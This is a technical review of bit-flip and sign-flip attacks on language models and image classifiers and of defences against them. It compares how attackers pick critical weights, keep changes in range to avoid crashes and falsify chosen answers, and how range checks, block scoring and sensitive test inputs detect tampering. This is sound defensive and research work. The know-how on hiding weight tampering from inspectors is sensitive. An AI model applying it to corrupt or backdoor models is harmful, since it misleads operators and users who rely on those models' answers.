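Before the attacks, the bfloat16 models scored between 0.53 and 0.77 on MMLU and between 0.83 and 0.96 on SST-2. Larger models were not reliably safer. On MMLU, any one of 15 bit flips could break Qwen3-4B in bfloat16, compared with 40 for Qwen3-14B. These counts may be too low, since the researchers tried only the 100 highest-scoring candidates.

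Flipping one bit of an INT8 weight changes it by at most 128 steps of the scale. The largest weight is usually about 127 steps, so hardly any flip can push a weight out of range, but no flip can multiply a weight by 65,536. This probably explains why attacks on the 8-bit weights alone sometimes needed more flips.

INT8 models also keep some weights in 16-bit form, and these are worth checking. In Gemma 3 12B, Guo and colleagues found no single flip among the 8-bit weights that was enough, but they found 22 on MMLU when they included the 16-bit weights. They describe the 16-bit weights as one-dimensional blocks, such as those of the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. If all 22 flips are in such blocks, as the comparison suggests, checking the blocks would take almost no computation. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has about 270,000 normalisation weights,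 or 0.003% of the model.

A distribution test cannot detect a single flip. Each large feed-forward matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has about 59 million weights, so changing one weight moves the cumulative distribution by at most 1 part in 59 million. That is about 15,000 times smaller than the critical value of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for samples of that size. Guo and colleagues did not run a detector on the altered weights and based their claim of stealth only on the range limit.

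### What the range limit costs, and what it prevents

Guo and colleagues also ran an older gradient method with and without the range limit. The table lists each version's resulting accuracy and number of flips. The Llama and Phi models were in INT8, and the attack could target any of their weights. Qwen-1.8B was in 32-bit form.

| Model and test | Older method, no limit | Older method, in range | ImpactScore, in range |
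|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 0.00 after 3 | 0.07 after 7 | 0.00 after 1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SST-2 | 0.88 after 2 | 0.00 after 31 | 0.00 after 1 |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU | 0.23 after 2 | 0.23 after 2 | 0.00 after 1 |
| Phi-3-mini, SST-2 | 0.00 after 2 | 0.00 after 1 | 0.00 after 1 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SST-2 | 0.73 after 4, then a numerical error | 0.01 after 13 | 0.00 after 1 |

The limit more than doubled the number of flips needed for Llama on MMLU but added none for Phi-3-mini. These are the best of three runs, so differences of a flip or two may be due to chance. The choice of weight mattered more than the limit, since ImpactScore needed only one flip in every row.

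On Qwen-1.8B the limit helped the attacker, because it prevented a crash. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot exceed about 3.4 × 10^38. If a flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38 and the network multiplies that weight by an input of 3, the result exceeds this maximum and the computer records infinity. A normalisation layer may then divide infinity by infinity, which is undefined, so the computer returns "not a number" (NaN). Any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN, so it soon spreads to the outputs and the loss. Software that tries to pick a word from such outputs typically stops with an error, which alerts the operator to a problem without any inspection of the weights.

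*TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026), a later paper on falsifying chosen answers, reports such failures in all three bfloat16 models tested. Without the limit, a gradient method's first flip caused an error in each model. With the limit, the same method needed 8, 20 and 41 flips to reach its goal, while ImpactScore needed 4, 7 and 13. The paper's stated reason for the limit is to keep the model running, not to hide the changes.

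Storing weights in INT8 removes the warning sign of invalid numbers, even when an attack doesn't try to keep the changed weights in range. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in a language model adapted to control a robot. Ten or more flips produced invalid numbers in bfloat16, but 300 flips in INT8 produced none and barely changed the robot's movements.

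### Normal weights and broken answers

The flips that Guo and colleagues found were well hidden in the weights, but a few trial questions would expose the damage. An accuracy of 0.00 on MMLU means that the damaged model got none of the 100 questions right. Someone guessing among four answers would miss all 100 with a probability of 0.75^100, or about 3 in 10 trillion, and a model that always answered A would get roughly a quarter right. The scoring required an exact match with the reference answer, so the models had most likely stopped producing valid answers. In *TFL*, Guo and colleagues describe the output of such models as nonsensical or obviously corrupted.

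The damage also spread to other tasks. Flips selected on MMLU reduced Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to 0.00 on SST-2 and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, the two models still scored 0.32 and 0.41. The scoring method may explain the difference. A common way to score four-choice tests is to compare only the probabilities of the four given answers, so a model that writes gibberish still scores at least around chance.

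Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, provide evidence for this explanation. They tested single flips in INT8 weights, using each of several existing methods to choose 64 flips per model. Of the 64 flips that AttentionBreaker chose in Llama-2-7B, 60 made the model's preferred output something other than A, B, C or D, often a line break, on at least 90% of MMLU questions. Yet after 63 of the 64 flips, the model kept more than half of its original 47.1% accuracy, which would be impossible if those invalid outputs counted as wrong. The scoring must have compared only the four letters, and the models had probably fallen to about chance. An operator who monitors only this kind of accuracy could conclude that the model is weak and miss that it has mostly stopped giving valid answers.

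Some flips left accuracy nearly intact but changed the pattern of answers. Using the gradient search from *Bit-Flip Attack*, Wang and colleagues found at least 14 flips in Llama-2-7B that each removed less than a tenth of its accuracy but left the model giving one answer, usually A, to more than half of the questions. An operator could notice this by comparing how often the model chooses each letter with a record from the original model. This check would miss some damaging flips, since at least 31 of the 64 flips in Mistral-7B cut accuracy by half or more without any one answer dominating.

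### Quieter damage

In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model give wrong answers while keeping its text fluent. Fifty bit flips reduced the accuracy of an INT8 version of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K from 65.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of its text at 63.0 out of 100, down from 66.0. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per word or word fragment, rose from 19.5 to 60.4. When the researchers asked the altered model for the world's tallest mountain, it named Mauna Kea in an ordinary sentence. Fifty flips selected with AttentionBreaker's method instead reduced accuracy and naturalness to zero and raised perplexity to about 550,000.

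The naturalness ratings are generous, however, because the judge's instructions allowed 60 to 80 points for text that might be meaningless, as long as some words or phrases were recognisable. Another model, a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, had its naturalness rating on GSM8K fall from 91.2 to 60.8. An accuracy of 7.6% would stand out on a short mathematics test, although fluent text can pass for an ordinary model's mistakes in casual use.

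Xu and colleagues did not test the weights either. They argue that comparing hashes or checking gradients takes too much computation for models with billions of weights. They seem too pessimistic about a one-off inspection. An 8-billion-weight INT8 model takes up about 8 gigabytes, so a processor hashing one gigabyte per second would need about eight seconds. The attackers also have to compute gradients. In *SBFA*, Guo and colleagues needed 67 seconds on a data-centre processor to compute the gradients of Qwen3-14B over 200 examples. The objection is stronger for small devices that would have to repeat the check continually, which are the devices Xu and colleagues have in mind.

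The damage in *TFL* is narrower still. Guo and colleagues tried to change a model's answers to two questions without changing its other behavior. They needed between 3 and 14 flips, depending on the model and number format. A single flip made Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, the ninth president of the United States, as the first. The model already gave his name some probability because he was a president. Making it answer "Sakiko" took eight flips and did more harm to other tasks.

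Trial questions are unlikely to include the two altered answers, but they might reveal side effects. After the attack, the INT8 version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 36% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, whereas Xu and colleagues measured 74.8% for an unaltered INT8 version. The two groups may have tested differently, and *TFL* gives no accuracy from before the attack, but the size of the gap suggests substantial damage. The side effects were milder in Qwen3-8B, which still scored 81% on GSM8K. The paper includes no test of the altered weights, so nobody has shown whether an inspector could find them.

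### Where the critical weights are

A critical flip is one that breaks the model on its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, many critical flips were in layer 1's down-projection, the matrix that carries the output of the layer's feed-forward block back into the residual stream. In Gemma 3 12B, the critical flips clustered in layers 11 to 17.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, offer an explanation. A layer multiplies each incoming number x_j by a weight w_jk and adds the product to its output y_k. Changing the weight therefore changes the output by

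Δy_k = x_j × Δw_jk

In the small language model OPT-125M, several failures were each traced to a single flip, and all the affected weights multiplied the same input channel, number 706. That channel reached values of about 6, while the surrounding channels mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. The same weight change could therefore alter the layer's output about 30 times more through channel 706 than through a surrounding channel.

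The gradient for w_jk is also proportional to x_j, which helps explain why gradient-based scores identify these weights. For a fixed curvature with respect to the output, the curvature with respect to the weight grows with x_j², so an input 30 times larger makes the weight's curvature 900 times larger. An in-range flip at such a weight should therefore noticeably disturb the gradient on ordinary text, which could help an inspector detect it. None of these papers reports the gradient after an in-range flip.

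*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) examines individual weights with extreme influence, which also sit mostly in down-projections. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples. Setting the known critical weights to zero, an in-range change, multiplied the model's perplexity by 3,663. But zeroing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect, so a defender cannot find the critical weights by size alone.

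Clustering helps a defender who can protect or frequently check only part of a model. *SANAI* reports that the fragile layers in the networks it examined tend to hold few weights. Gao and colleagues protected one early layer of a robot controller, which held 3.1% of its weights, and then let the attacker search the remaining weights again. The robot still succeeded in 60% of its tasks after 100 flips, whereas similar controllers without protection failed completely after one to five flips.

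Protecting a single component of a language model may not be enough. When Guo and colleagues excluded the layer 1 down-projection of Llama 3.1 8B, which holds about 0.7% of the model's weights, they still found 18 critical flips, most of them in the layer 0 down-projection. Protecting both matrices would cover about 1.5% of the weights, but they did not test this. In *TFL*, protecting the output layer of Qwen3-8B raised the number of flips needed from 3 to 17 in INT8 but only from 4 to 5 in bfloat16.

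Protecting individual bits works worse. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes an attack that steers a shopping assistant towards a chosen brand. Blocking the 100 most critical bits lowered the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B only from 97.3% to 95.0%, presumably because neighbouring weights were nearly as useful to the attacker. Liu and Chen spread the influence of extreme channels across many others by rotating the layer's inputs and compensating in the weights. This keeps the layer's function the same apart from rounding, but means that reproducing the effect of a critical flip takes thousands of bit changes.

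An inspector can also look for a damaged layer without a trusted copy. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, multiply each layer's contribution by factors between 0.6 and 1.4 and add up the resulting changes in the loss, ignoring their signs. They use "block" for what Guo and colleagues call a layer:

score of a block = Σ over factors α of |loss(α) − loss(1)|

Amplifying a damaged block's contribution sharply raised the loss, and reducing that contribution lowered it. The damaged block had the highest score in all eight cases, four in a 3-billion-weight Llama model and four in an 8-billion-weight one. The method raised no false alarm on a clean copy of the smaller model. Removing the damaged block's contribution raised the smaller model's MMLU accuracy from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the flip. *LM-Fix* instead compares the model's output on a stored test input with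 a saved reference.

Karamat and colleagues made the task easier for *BitFlipScope* by choosing flips that caused severe damage and using only one clean model for comparison. They did not test changes like those in *TFL*, which leave the loss on ordinary questions much closer to normal. One clean model gives little evidence of how often healthy blocks in other models would look abnormal.

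## Sign flips chosen by weight size compared with changes chosen by gradient

Most of the attacks described so far used gradients to choose their targets, which requires input data and, for a large model, a lot of memory. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, showed that an attacker can often succeed without either. Their method, Deep Neural Lesion (DNL), picks some of the largest weights in a network's early layers and reverses their signs, so that 0.9 becomes −0.9. It uses no data and never runs the network. A one-pass variant, 1P-DNL, runs the network once on random input and combines each weight's size with gradient information.

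### Why size might predict damage

A sign flip changes a weight w by −2w. If no other weight changes, the expansion of the loss becomes

change in loss ≈ −2wg + 2w²h

where g is the weight's gradient and h is its own curvature, the diagonal entry of the curvature matrix H. Galil and colleagues argue that g is close to zero after training, so the curvature term dominates. If h is also roughly equal across a layer, the largest weight does the most damage.

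Equal curvature is a strong assumption for language models. Curvature is so much higher on the extreme input channel of OPT-125M that a weight there could matter more than a weight 20 times as large elsewhere in the layer.

1P-DNL scores weights by both size and gradient, so it does not select purely by gradient either. It uses the gradient of the sum of the network's outputs rather than of the loss, so the weights it selects do not necessarily have large loss gradients on real data.

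### Damage to image classifiers

Galil and colleagues tested both methods on 48 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the relative accuracy drop, the measure used for the digit classifiers, as a percentage.

| Network | DNL, 1 flip | 1P-DNL, 1 flip | DNL, 10 flips | 1P-DNL, 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 99.4 | 51.9 | 99.9 |
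| MobileNet-V2 | 22.4 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.2 | 17.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| VGG-16 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 3.5 | 1.5 | 90.7 | 12.8 |

With either method, ten flips removed more than 60% of the accuracy of 42 of the 48 networks. Random sign flips did far less harm, and many of the networks withstood 100,000 of them. Individual entries may be unreliable, because the paper gives two different figures for DNL on ResNet-50 after eight flips, 99.7% and 40.8%.

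In Galil and colleagues' full results for a single flip, 1P-DNL did more damage than DNL to 15 networks, less to 14, and the same amount to 19. These results don't support their statement that adding gradient information consistently increases the damage. Where the damage was identical, both methods probably flipped the same weight because size outweighed the gradient in the combined score. In a separate comparison of scoring rules, some networks that resisted flips chosen by size were vulnerable to flips chosen by curvature-based scores, and others showed the reverse.

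A weight's location mattered at least as much as its size. In one version of ShuffleNetV2, whose largest weights are in late layers, flipping the sign of the network's largest weight reduced accuracy by 0.13%, while flipping the sign of the largest weight in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%.

### Damage to language models

Galil and colleagues tested language models on 50 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. Before the attacks, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking solved 78% of them, Qwen3-4B 86% and Nemotron Nano 8B 94%. The table shows the relative accuracy drop and the number of sign flips.

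| Model and weights searched | DNL | 1P-DNL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, first five blocks | 100% after 2 | 72% after 1, 100% after 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, all layers | 100% after 7 | Never 90% in 100 flips |
| Qwen3-4B, first five blocks | 2% after 30 | 95% after 28 |
| Qwen3-4B, all layers | 100% after 14 | 95% after 4 |
| Nemotron Nano 8B, first five blocks | 100% after 32 | 100% after 17 |
| Nemotron Nano 8B, all layers | 93% after 87 | Never 90% in 100 flips |

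Neither method is better in every case, and the best part of the model to search also varies. Which signs are flipped matters, since Nemotron Nano still solved 92% of the problems after 100 random sign flips in its first five blocks.

The damage is easy to notice when someone uses the model. After two flips, Qwen3-30B-A3B repeated one sentence about helping with the solution instead of solving anything. Galil and colleagues use "stealth" to mean only that the changes are few and hard to trace to a cause. They did not run a detector on the altered weights.

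### What a sign flip preserves

A sign flip leaves the absolute value of a floating-point weight exactly as it was, so no statistic computed from absolute values can change. The histogram of absolute values stays the same, and so do these norms:

L1 = Σ|w_i|  L2 = √(Σw_i²)

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the L2 norm of all its entries, so sign flips don't change it either, even if an attacker flips the sign of every weight in the network. Ding's Weibull curve would also stay the same, because it is fitted to the sizes of the weights.

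Statistics that depend on sign do change. In the signed histogram, one weight moves from its bin to the mirror-image bin on the other side of zero. The sum of the weight's row changes by −2w. The singular values generally change as well, as a small matrix shows:

| | Before | After one sign flip |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) | rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
| Row sums | 2 and 2 | 2 and 0 |
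| Singular values | 2 and 0 | 1.41 and 1.41 |
| Frobenius norm | 2 | 2 |

The effect is usually much smaller in a large layer. Flipping the sign of one weight w can't move any singular value by more than 2\|w\|. In a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights with no dominant row or column, the flip typically moves the largest singular value by about a thousandth of that limit.

An inspector has a better chance of spotting a flipped sign in a small image kernel. A common kernel for detecting horizontal edges has the rows (1, 2, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −2, −1). Its weights sum to zero, so it does not respond to plain areas of an image. Changing the 2 to −2 makes the sum −4, and the kernel then responds to plain areas. DNL flips at most one weight per kernel, because a second flip can partly cancel the first. An inspector without a trusted copy could therefore search the early layers for kernels in which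 one weight's sign does not fit the weights around it. Trained kernels are less regular than this example, and Galil and colleagues did not test such a check.

In the difference from an exact trusted copy, each flip appears as −2w.

None of these quantities is preserved in INT8, where flipping a weight's top bit moves it by 128 steps instead of negating it. For example, 100 becomes −28 and 5 becomes −123.

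### The largest weight and the range check

A range check can detect sign flips chosen by weight size. Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.7 to 0.9. Flipping the sign of the 0.9 gives −0.9, which is below the original minimum. Flipping the weight with the largest absolute value in a layer always produces a value outside the original range, unless the layer also contains a weight of the same size and opposite sign.

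DNL begins with the largest weight in the layers it searches, which is therefore also the largest in its own layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two flips that reduced accuracy to zero changed the two largest candidate weights. These weights were in different matrices, so each was the largest candidate in its matrix, and a range check with separate limits for each matrix should catch both flips. The range limit that Guo and colleagues imposed on their single flips would normally rule out both flips.

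The check has to use the signed minimum and maximum, because a sign flip doesn't change the largest absolute value. A single range for the whole model could also miss the flip, because another layer may contain a larger weight of the opposite sign.

### A worked example with three weights

The table gives the sizes of the gradients and changes for three positive weights. Their gradients are negative, so lowering any of the weights raises the loss. To first order, flipping a weight's sign raises the loss by 2 × weight × gradient size.

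| Weight | Gradient size | Size of change | Predicted rise in loss | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.018 | Magnitude |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | Gradient |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | Product of the two |

Each rule picks a different weight. Choosing by weight magnitude produces the largest difference from a trusted copy, 18 times the difference from choosing by gradient, but the smallest predicted effect on the loss. Choosing by the product of weight magnitude and gradient magnitude, the score Levy and colleagues used on the digit classifiers, produces the largest first-order effect on the loss with a change of intermediate size.

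Curvature can change this ranking. If all three weights have curvature h, it adds 2w²h to the predicted rises in loss, which is 1.62h, 0.005h and 0.18h. Once h exceeds about 0.03, flipping the largest weight raises the loss most. At h = 1, the predicted rises are 1.638, 0.045 and 0.24. Galil and colleagues assume that curvature dominates in this way when they neglect the gradient.

The flip also changes the weight's own gradient by 2\|w\|h, so if the curvature h is equal, flipping the largest weight changes its gradient the most. If curvature instead makes both flips raise the loss by the same amount D, then 2w²h = D and each weight's gradient changes by D/\|w\|, which is larger for the smaller weight. For D = 0.09, the change is 0.1 for the weight of 0.9 and 1.8 for the weight of 0.05. The small weight needs much higher curvature to do as much damage as the large one, and that higher curvature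 makes its gradient change more.

### Large gradients on small weights

How often the rules select different weights depends on whether large weights tend to have large gradients. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest gradients during fine-tuning mostly belonged to small weights. This held both for the language model BERT-base, fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and for the image model ViT-Large, fine-tuned to classify small photographs. For each model, a plot of gradient size against weight size was roughly a hyperbola.

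The pattern did not hold in BERT's final classification layer, which starts from random weights. It was weaker in a ViT-Large trained from scratch, though it became clearer as training went on. The smallest 10% of weights also did not include all of the 0.001% with the largest gradients.

Zhou and colleagues measured the pattern by dividing the median size of the 0.01% of weights with the largest gradients by the size of the largest weight among the 80% with the smallest gradients. In the attention matrices of ViT-Large, the ratio was between 0.009 and 0.07. Because it compares a median with a maximum, the ratio would be small even if weight size and gradient were unrelated. It would then be about 0.13 for a few million normally distributed weights, and lower if there were a few outliers. The ratios of 0.04 to 0.20 in the smaller ViT-Tiny are therefore weak evidence of any relation. A plot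 of weight size against gradient can also look hyperbolic when the two are unrelated, since few weights would be extreme in both by chance.

If the relation is real, selecting by magnitude and by gradient will usually pick different weights during fine-tuning. If the relation were an exact hyperbola, weight times gradient would be the same for every weight, so every sign flip would have the same first-order effect on the loss. An attacker could then keep the weight difference small by flipping small weights, though flipping large ones would still tend to do more damage because of the curvature term.

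The relation may be less relevant to trained image classifiers. Galil and colleagues protected the weights that DNL ranks highest, then attacked ResNet-50 with the gradient search from *Bit-Flip Attack*. Ten flips reduced the network's accuracy by a relative 93.9% with no weights protected, 39.1% with about 250 protected, and 1.3% with 1% protected. The gradient search evidently depended on many of the weights that selection by magnitude would choose. The overlap was smaller in MobileNet-V2, where accuracy still dropped by 44.3% with 1% of the weights protected.

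### Why 500 sign flips did so little

Sign flips can also fail to damage a model. Almalky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied a gradient-based search to language models in *How Vulnerable are Large Language Models (LLMs) against Adversarial Bit-Flip Attacks?* Guo and colleagues quote their result that Qwen-1.8B still had 94% accuracy on SST-2, the sentiment test, after 500 sign flips. In contrast, only two sign flips reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on mathematics to zero.

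The most likely cause is that the search chose weights too small for a sign flip to matter. *Ghosting Your LLM* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual gradient search as trying flips on the weights with the highest gradients, regardless of their size, so it can pick small ones. The gradient search that Guo and colleagues ran on the same model could also enlarge small weights with in-range exponent flips, and it needed only 13 flips.

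The tasks also differ, since SST-2 asks for a single judgement, while a mathematics problem needs a long answer in which early errors can accumulate. Galil and colleagues suggest that this accumulation makes language models more sensitive to random sign flips. They also report a mean relative drop of 82% for BERT on SST-2 after 10 to 100 sign flips, which would suggest that a single-judgement task does little to limit the damage. But that drop implies an accuracy of about 16%, and a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. Random damage does not normally make a classifier wrong so reliably, so the BERT result can't show how much the task matters. Nobody in these studies ran DNL on Qwen-1.8B, so differences between the models may also explain part of the gap.

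Wang and colleagues compared the selection rules on the same three language models, flipping one bit of an INT8 weight at a time. The table shows how many of each rule's 64 flips removed at least a tenth of the model's accuracy on MMLU.

| Selection rule | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude (DNL) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Magnitude with one pass (1P-DNL) | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| Gradient search | 4 | 5 | 45 |

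In Wang and colleagues' experiments, selecting weights by gradient did more damage than selecting them by magnitude, but the INT8 format puts selection by magnitude at a disadvantage. Flipping the top bit moves every INT8 weight by 128 steps, so choosing a larger weight doesn't produce a larger change. A weight of 127 becomes −1, which almost removes it, whereas a floating-point sign flip would change it to −127, moving it about twice as far. These results therefore don't show that selection by gradient is better for floating-point sign flips.

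Removing a large weight can still ruin a model's accuracy if the weight's input is also large. *Ghosting Your LLM* scored weights by multiplying their size by the strength of their input, and broke INT8 and 4-bit models with between one and six flips. One flip lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU score from 61.5% to 23.1%, which is about chance. But such weights are rare. When Wang and colleagues tried 64 weights chosen with an earlier form of this score, only one in Llama-2-7B and one in Mistral-7B cut accuracy by half or more.

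Combining size with curvature may work better than either alone. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, July 2026) compared 25 sign flips chosen by both with 25 chosen by 1P-DNL. The flips chosen by both did more damage in all ten combinations of image classifier and dataset. They reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 89.0% to 0.5%, while 1P-DNL's reduced it to 50.3%. On SST-2, they reduced BERT's accuracy from 93.1% to 49.7%, while 1P-DNL's reduced it to 69.2%.

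The size of the advantage is doubtful, because 1P-DNL performed much worse here than in its original paper. In Rahaman and colleagues' test, 25 sign flips chosen by 1P-DNL lowered VGG-16's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, whereas Galil and colleagues reported a relative drop of 88.9% after ten flips. The two groups used different versions of the networks, and differences in implementation may also have contributed.

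### Which choice is harder to detect

No study here tested both selection rules against the same weight or gradient detectors. The table therefore compares single floating-point sign flips by arithmetic where that gives a definite answer, and otherwise by inference.

| Inspection | Which choice is harder to detect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and histogram of absolute values | Both are invisible | Arithmetic |
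| Signed range check for each layer | Gradient, if it picks a weight well inside the range | Arithmetic for the largest weight |
| Signed histogram | Gradient, if it picks a small weight in a crowded bin | Inference |
| Row sums and kernel sums | Gradient, if it picks a small weight | Inference from the change of 2\|w\| |
| Exact trusted copy | Neither can hide | Arithmetic |
| Base model before fine-tuning | Gradient, if it picks a small weight | Inference |
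| Gradients on ordinary inputs | Unclear; magnitude may be harder to detect at equal damage | Inference from the quadratic formula |

How easily a comparison with the base model reveals a sign flip depends on how much fine-tuning changes the weights. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of ViT-Large on two image collections and measured an average L2 distance of 0.83 from the original. Flipping the sign of a single weight of 0.9 would change it by 1.8, while flipping a weight of 0.05 would change it by only 0.1, which is easier to mistake for an ordinary result of training.

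These advantages are per flip, and an attacker who chooses small weights may need many more flips. Reversing 324 weights of size 0.05 produces the same L2 distance as reversing one weight of size 0.9. If each small flip does little damage, as on Qwen-1.8B, selection by gradient could change the weights more in total.

Changes chosen by gradient can also become detectable from the norm if the attacker uses exponent flips to increase the effect of small weights. A sign flip leaves the norm unchanged whatever the weight's size, but an exponent flip changes the weight's absolute value, and therefore the exact norm and the histogram of absolute values. The effect of one exponent flip in a large matrix is tiny, but an inspector who knows the original norm precisely could notice it.

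## Sensitive test inputs and checksums

A defender who once held the clean model can keep a small record of it and later check the running model against that record. The record can hold the model's outputs on a few chosen inputs, which suits a model on someone else's server, where the defender can send queries but can't read the weights or hash the file. It can also hold checksums of groups of weights, which suits a machine the defender controls, where faults or tampering may change the weights in memory.

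### Choosing inputs by their gradient

In 2019, He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an early version of the first method. Let f(W, x) be the list of outputs that a network with weights W gives for an input x. A small change Δw to the weights changes the outputs by approximately

Δf ≈ (∂f/∂W) · Δw

The defender does not know Δw in advance, so He and colleagues look for an input whose outputs respond strongly to the weights in general. They measure this by adding up the squares of all the gradient entries, over every output i and every weight j:

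S(x) = Σ_i Σ_j (∂f_i/∂w_j)²

They start from an ordinary image and adjust its pixels in small steps to raise S while keeping the image close to the original. They then store the clean model's outputs for the finished image. The defender needs no correct labels because S uses the gradient of the outputs rather than of the loss.

In their experiments, He and colleagues included only the last layer in W, reasoning that all known attacks change it. Changing a neuron's outgoing weights has no effect when the neuron outputs zero, so they generated 500 candidate images and selected small sets whose images together activated as many neurons as possible.

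The tests covered four kinds of tampering. Tampering counted as detected if at least one image received a different top label. The table shows the percentage of cases missed for each number of images.

| Tampering | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 5.93 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Retraining that makes a classifier misread stop signs | 12.26 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
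| Retraining that turns stop signs into a speed limit | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 48.93 | 15.56 | 4.72 | 0.04 |

These figures support the paper's claim of a detection rate above 99.95% with fewer than ten images. The last row is doubtful, because another table in the paper shows that 18 images are needed to miss only 0.1% of lower-precision models. Either way, the chosen images have a large advantage over ordinary ones. To miss no more than 0.01% of the first kind of stop-sign tampering, a defender needed only three chosen images, compared with 166 ordinary ones.

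He and colleagues reported zero false positives, which follows from their assumption that an unaltered network always gives the same output for the same input. All four kinds of tampering change many weights at once, so the detection rate does not apply to a single in-range flip.

### Changes that the stored outputs miss

The last layer is a convenient example because the formula for Δf is exact there. A class's score is z = w·a, where a lists the outputs of the neurons feeding into the layer, so the gradient of z with respect to w is a. Suppose there are three such neurons and the defender has stored the scores for two images. Image A gives a = (3, 1, 0) and image B gives a = (1, 2, 0).

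| Change to the three weights | Change in score, image A | Change in score, image B |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| (0.1, −0.3, 0) | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

The second change is orthogonal to the gradient for image A because its effects through the first two weights cancel exactly, so only image B reveals it. The third change is the largest, but it is orthogonal to both gradients, so neither image reveals it. It would still affect the output for any image that activates the third neuron.

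With k images, the defender has at most k independent gradients for each class's weights. If 512 neurons feed into the layer, eight images leave at least 504 independent directions in which a class's weights can move without changing its score on any of the images. An accidental change is unlikely to be exactly orthogonal to the stored gradients, but it will usually be nearly orthogonal. A random change to 512 weights typically moves a score about 1/√512 (roughly 1/23) as much as a change of the same length along the gradient.

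A defender who sees only labels misses more changes than one who sees the class probabilities. If the top two scores are 5.0 and 4.8, lowering the first by 0.1 changes the probabilities but not the label. In the backdoor test, He and colleagues used one image and missed 5.93% of cases when they compared only the top label, but none when they compared all the class probabilities to two decimal places.

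### Inputs near a decision boundary

In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) designed their test for services that return only a label. They look for inputs close to a decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score, because a slight change in the weights can switch the label. One method pushes test images just across a boundary with small pixel changes. Another selects test images whose labels change when the defender adds a little random noise to every weight. A third uses images of random black and white pixels, far from anything in the training data.

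The tests covered five kinds of tampering with digit classifiers: rounding the weights to 8 bits, setting small weights to zero, fine-tuning, watermarking and adding a backdoor. In the first four, fewer than 2% of ordinary test images changed label. Images pushed across a decision boundary changed label far more often, up to 79% of them after the zeroing of small weights and 86% after watermarking. The backdoor changed the label of about 5% of ordinary images and 46% of random-pixel images.

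If each input has a probability p of changing label, and the inputs behave independently, then s inputs detect the tampering with probability

c = 1 − (1 − p)^s

The defender would need 86 ordinary images or eight random-pixel images to have a 99% chance of detecting the backdoor. These numbers assume that each image's label changes independently of the others, which is optimistic because inputs near the same stretch of the decision boundary probably change label together.

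To find how small a change their test can detect, Le Merrer and Trédan also set weights below a threshold to zero, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001. The changed weights generally stay within their layer's original range, because a layer's weights usually lie on both sides of zero. At a threshold of 0.004, the network's accuracy fell by 0.02%, but it gave all 100 chosen inputs the same labels as before. At 0.003, the weights still differed from the originals, but accuracy on the 10,000 test images stayed at 98.49%.

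### What later tests found

The guarantee of zero false positives was the first claim to need qualification. In *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021) note that hardware and compilers differ in how they round numbers, so an unaltered network can give slightly different outputs on the defender's computer and on the server. They therefore raise an alarm only when the difference exceeds a threshold. In their experiments, rounding changed the outputs far less than a backdoor did, but a test with a threshold also misses weight changes that alter the outputs too little to exceed it.

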